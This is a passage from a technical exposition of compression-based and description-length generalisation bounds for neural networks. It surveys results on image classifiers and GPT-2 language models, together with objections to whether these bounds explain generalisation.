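The choice of centre affects whether the class contains a good predictor, which a bound on the gap does not measure. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the integers modulo 19. Suppose we observe $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. The function $f(x)=x$ fits, and it belongs to the class of functions $a_1x+a_0$. A cubic polynomial from the class $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$ also fits. Both classes contain 361 functions and have the same bound on the gap, but the two fitted functions predict different values at 0. Most people would choose the first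 class, for reasons that come from outside the theory.

The regression bound of Koehler and colleagues is consistent with this. A ball around zero works well when the true weights $w^*$ are close enough to zero, and their distance from zero adds the term $\|w^*\|\sqrt{\tau/m}$ to the bound. If we had reason to expect weights near some other vector $w_0$, we could subtract $w_0\cdot x$ from every label and use the same theorem.

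The argument applies less directly to the weights of a deep network. Later layers transform the outputs of earlier ones, so moving a ball of weight matrices does more than add a fixed function to every output. The norm of the ball's centre can therefore affect complexity, as in Magen and Shamir's results on distance from initialisation. A small norm can reduce complexity by limiting how much each layer magnifies changes in the others.

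## Bounds for networks with short descriptions

A bound based on the number of networks in a class treats them all alike, even though we usually expect some to fit real data much better than others. We can build that expectation into a bound by describing each network in bits and giving shorter descriptions to the networks we find more plausible. The bound for a trained network then depends on the length of its description rather than the size of the class.

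### A weighted union bound

Choose a code before seeing the data, and let $|h|$ be the number of bits in the description of classifier $h$. If no description is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality states that

$$\sum_h2^{-|h|}\le1.$$

An ordinary union bound divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the classifiers. Instead, we give $h$ the share $\delta\,2^{-|h|}$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the generalisation gap of $h$ exceeds $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to the share of $h$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier satisfies

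$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

If all descriptions have the same length, this is the direct argument for finite classes, so the gain comes from unequal lengths. With 32 bits per weight, the network in the running example has a description of 643,200 bits, and its bound is 1.93 for 60,000 examples. Suppose we add one bit at the start to indicate whether a compressed description or the full list of weights follows. If training finds a network that compresses to 5,000 bits, including that first bit, or about a quarter of a bit per weight, its gap is at most 0.17 at $\delta=0.01$. The class still contains every network with 32-bit weights, but the bound is vacuous for those that don't compress.

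Massart's lemma doesn't make this distinction. It bounds an average over random signs, which is a single number for the whole set of networks and never decreases when networks are added. For the $2^{5{,}000}$ networks with 5,000-bit descriptions, the lemma gives a bound of 0.36 on the gap, including the confidence term.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when the training error is small. A sharper tail bound, due to Chernoff, shows that if $R(h)>\hat R(h)$, then

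$$\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{R}+(1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-R}\le\frac{|h|\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

For the 5,000-bit network, this bound limits the error rate to 5.6% if the network makes no training errors and to 10.7% if its training error is 2%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 17% and 19%. The sharper bound is below 1 unless the network gets every training example wrong, so comparing it with the error rate of guessing is a better test of its usefulness.

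### Measuring compression instead of proving it

Norm-based proofs assume that an error in one layer grows by the full spectral norm of every later layer. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found that random errors in trained networks tend to shrink instead. The 100 by 100 matrix with every entry 0.01 shows how this can happen. It preserves the length of an input whose coordinates are all equal but shrinks random noise to about a tenth of its length.

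This stability allows heavy compression. Arora and colleagues replace each weight matrix by its correlations with random sign matrices, which are fixed before training and so don't count towards the description. The resulting error resembles random noise, and later layers dampen it.

They applied the theory to VGG-19, an image classifier with a validation error of 7.6% on CIFAR-10. One layer with 2.4 million parameters had an effective count of only 23,000, but another with 590,000 had an effective count of 3.5 million. The seven layers they list have about 4.2 million effective parameters in total, compared with 50,000 training images, and this total leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for depth. The resulting bound is far better than the norm-based bounds they computed, the smallest of which was about $10^{15}$, but it is still vacuous.

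Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed trained networks with existing software and counted the bits in the compressed versions. For LeNet-5, a network with 431,000 weights trained on MNIST, they set all but 1.5% of the weights to zero and rounded each remaining weight to one of 16 values.

They also used the fact that small changes to the weights hardly affect the predictions. In PAC-Bayes terms, a prior proportional to $2^{-|h|}$ gives a single network a divergence of about $|h|\ln2$. Adding random noise to the weights can reduce this divergence. For LeNet-5, the noise reduced the effective size from 8.1 to 6.2 kilobytes. The guarantee then applies to the noisy network's average error.

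These bounds can be useful where norm products are not, mainly because we can measure how much compression changes the training error. With a code, we can round one trained network as coarsely as we like, run it on the training data and put the rounded network's training error into the formula. A covering argument must guarantee in advance that rounding the weights changes the outputs only slightly, for every network in the class. Description lengths also add across layers, whereas norms multiply.

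### Image classifiers

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtained much shorter descriptions by restricting training itself. They write the weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a short vector of $d$ trainable numbers. Only $w$ needs describing. For MNIST, $w$ has 1,000 entries, each with one of seven values, so each entry takes at most 2.8 bits. The description also includes the list of values and how often each occurs. Choosing $d$ or other settings after seeing the results adds only a few bits. For example, choosing the best of eight combinations costs three.

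The table compares their bounds with those of Zhou and colleagues, all at 95% confidence.

| Data | Network | Compression | Description | Error bound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | pruning | 51,000 bits | 46% | 90% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | random subspace | 3,100 bits | 11.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | small convolutional | random subspace | 9,800 bits | 58.2% | 90% |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | pruning | 2.9 million bits | 96.5% | 99.9% |
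| ImageNet | MobileViT | random subspace | 380,000 bits | about 94% | 99.9% |

All the bounds are better than guessing but well above the error rates of good networks. The pruned MobileNet had a validation error of 40% before the noise was added. Bazinet and colleagues trained ordinary networks that misclassified 0.5% of MNIST test images and 5.8% of CIFAR-10 test images.

Much of the difference comes from training errors. If the compressed CIFAR-10 network made none, its 9,800 bits would give a bound of about 13%. Its actual bound of 58.2% implies that it misclassifies roughly a third of its training images.

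The bounds depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a better bound for a convolutional network than for a fully connected one with the same number of weights. Shuffling the pixels removed that advantage. With shuffled labels, every bound on the error was 100%.

A counting argument explains the result for shuffled labels. There are $2^{60{,}000}$ ways to label 60,000 examples with two classes, and fewer than $2^{k+1}$ networks have descriptions of at most $k$ bits. A network that fits random labels therefore almost certainly needs close to 60,000 bits, and at that length Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of 0.59, slightly above the error rate of random guessing.

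The bounds were also nearly the same for stochastic gradient descent as for training on the full dataset at every step. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, they were 11.6% and 11.2% respectively. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that randomness in the optimiser may help but is not necessary to explain good generalisation.

Using some of the data to choose the code can give much lower bounds. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the training set, described the final network by its difference from that one, and evaluated the bound on the remaining data. They obtained bounds of 1.4% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR-10. But the best bounds came from leaving the first network unchanged, so the remaining data effectively served as a test set. They argue that such bounds don't explain the learning in the first stage.

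### Language models

Language models raise two further problems. The tokens (words or word fragments) in a text are not independent, and the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat each document as one example and average the loss over its tokens. To limit the loss, they mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

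$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}}+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

With about 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, for example, the loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits. The range of the loss then multiplies the square-root term in the weighted union bound.

They trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 to 849 million parameters on OpenWebText, which has more than nine billion tokens. Their compression method combines the random subspace with low-rank updates to some of the weight matrices. For the smallest model, the bound is 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing, and the model's validation loss is 10.5. The bound on its error rate for predicting the next token is 96.4%.

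The uncompressed model has a validation loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound is 70.8. On a geometric average, it assigns the correct token about 70 times the probability that the compressed model does. The compressed model has the useful guarantee, but it often produces ungrammatical text, so hardly anyone would want to use it.

Lotfi and colleagues also conclude that larger models have better bounds and are more compressible, but the evidence for this is limited. The four larger models have bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, slightly below the smallest model's 12.12, but the bounds don't fall steadily with size. The bounds on next-token errors show no clear trend either. However, Lotfi and colleagues searched thoroughly for good training settings only for the smallest model, so the larger ones could probably get better bounds.

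*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose size and amount of training data grow together to make the best use of a computing budget. The number of parameters per token then stays constant. For example, at 20 tokens per parameter and 4 bits per parameter, the description takes 0.2 bits per token at every scale, so the weighted union bound would not improve as models grow.

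Finzi and colleagues instead use a version of Freedman's inequality, which allows each term in a sequence to depend on earlier ones and accounts for the variance of the loss. They find that both this variance and the error from storing the weights in fewer bits fall as models grow, which reduces the bound on the gap. They explain the fall in storage error by showing that the rate at which a model absorbs new information grows more slowly than its capacity.

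### Guarantees for the original network

A bound for a compressed network doesn't automatically apply to the original network. Arora and colleagues note that their theorem has this limitation, because they control the difference between the two networks only on the training examples. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues later extended those bounds to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021).

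Another approach is distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. A bound for the small network can then cover the large one if the two agree closely enough. Hsu, Ji and colleagues proved bounds of this kind in 2021. In 2020, Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura had used the complexity of the set of differences between original and compressed networks. According to Bazinet and colleagues, both results contain constants that cannot be computed, so they don't give numerical guarantees.

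Bazinet and colleagues avoid such constants by measuring disagreement directly. A network $f$ can be wrong only where a simpler surrogate $h$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so

$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr[f(x)\ne h(x)].$$

A description-length bound controls the first term. An exact binomial bound controls the second, using new inputs that need not be labelled. The original network can have any architecture and be trained by any method.

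| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, test error | 0.89% | 14.95% |
| Surrogate, bound | 2.45% | 20.15% |
| Original, test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Original, bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Original, norm-based bound | $3\times10^8$% | $4\times10^{21}$% |

These surrogates have descriptions of only about 300 bits because the descriptions cover only the changes made to networks already trained on 20% of the MNIST or 50% of the CIFAR-10 training set. On CIFAR-10, those changes made little difference. The objection to choosing a code with part of the data therefore also applies here.

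The method is most useful when labels are scarce. On MNIST, the disagreement set contains about 10,800 images. If we had their labels and the original network misclassified 0.5% of them, a simple test-set bound would be about 0.7%, much lower than 3.45%.

For language models, Bazinet and colleagues use distillation with computable constants. The original GPT-2 classifier labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and a surrogate with a description of about 2 kilobytes is trained partly on those labels. Because the surrogate is trained on the disagreement data, its description length enters the bound twice. The loss cannot exceed 0.18, and the bound on it is 0.152, while the test loss is 0.010. For DistilBERT, a smaller language model, the bound is 0.059 and the test loss is 0.012.

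### Do tight compression bounds explain generalisation?

Zhang and Louis, who found that path norms can change greatly with the optimiser, also tested the 2022 compression bounds. They object that the compressed network's training error makes up much of the bound. As the training set grows, this error rises towards the compressed network's test error, whereas modern networks usually have almost no training error. They argue that the bound therefore reflects how well the network was compressed more than why the original network generalises.

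This is a strong objection if the aim is to explain the original network's accuracy. A compressed network that misclassifies a third of its training images cannot explain why an ordinary network gets 94% of test images right. But it does show that a network with a very short description can learn a lot about the images. Lotfi and colleagues had left open how to relate the performance of the two networks.

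Zhang and Louis also found that the complexity term stayed almost constant as the training set grew, and was similar for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They take this as a sign that the term doesn't reflect the difficulty of learning. But they held the subspace dimension fixed in each comparison. This limits the description length for any dataset, because the description has a fixed number of entries, each with a fixed number of possible values. When Lotfi and colleagues chose the dimension separately for each dataset, the best description took 3,100 bits for MNIST, 9,800 for CIFAR-10 and about 34,000 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. So their second objection applies mainly to bounds with a fixed dimension.

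Lotfi and colleagues claim that compressible networks generalise, but not that networks which generalise must be compressible. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier is a counterexample to this converse. Its error rate on new data is about 0.004%, yet it misclassifies every example in the sample with reversed noise. A fixed classifier with that error rate would misclassify all $m$ examples with probability at most $0.00004^m$. Because the learned classifier does so for almost every training sample, a counting argument shows that describing the learned classifiers typically takes at least 14 bits per training example, which is far too many for a useful bound.
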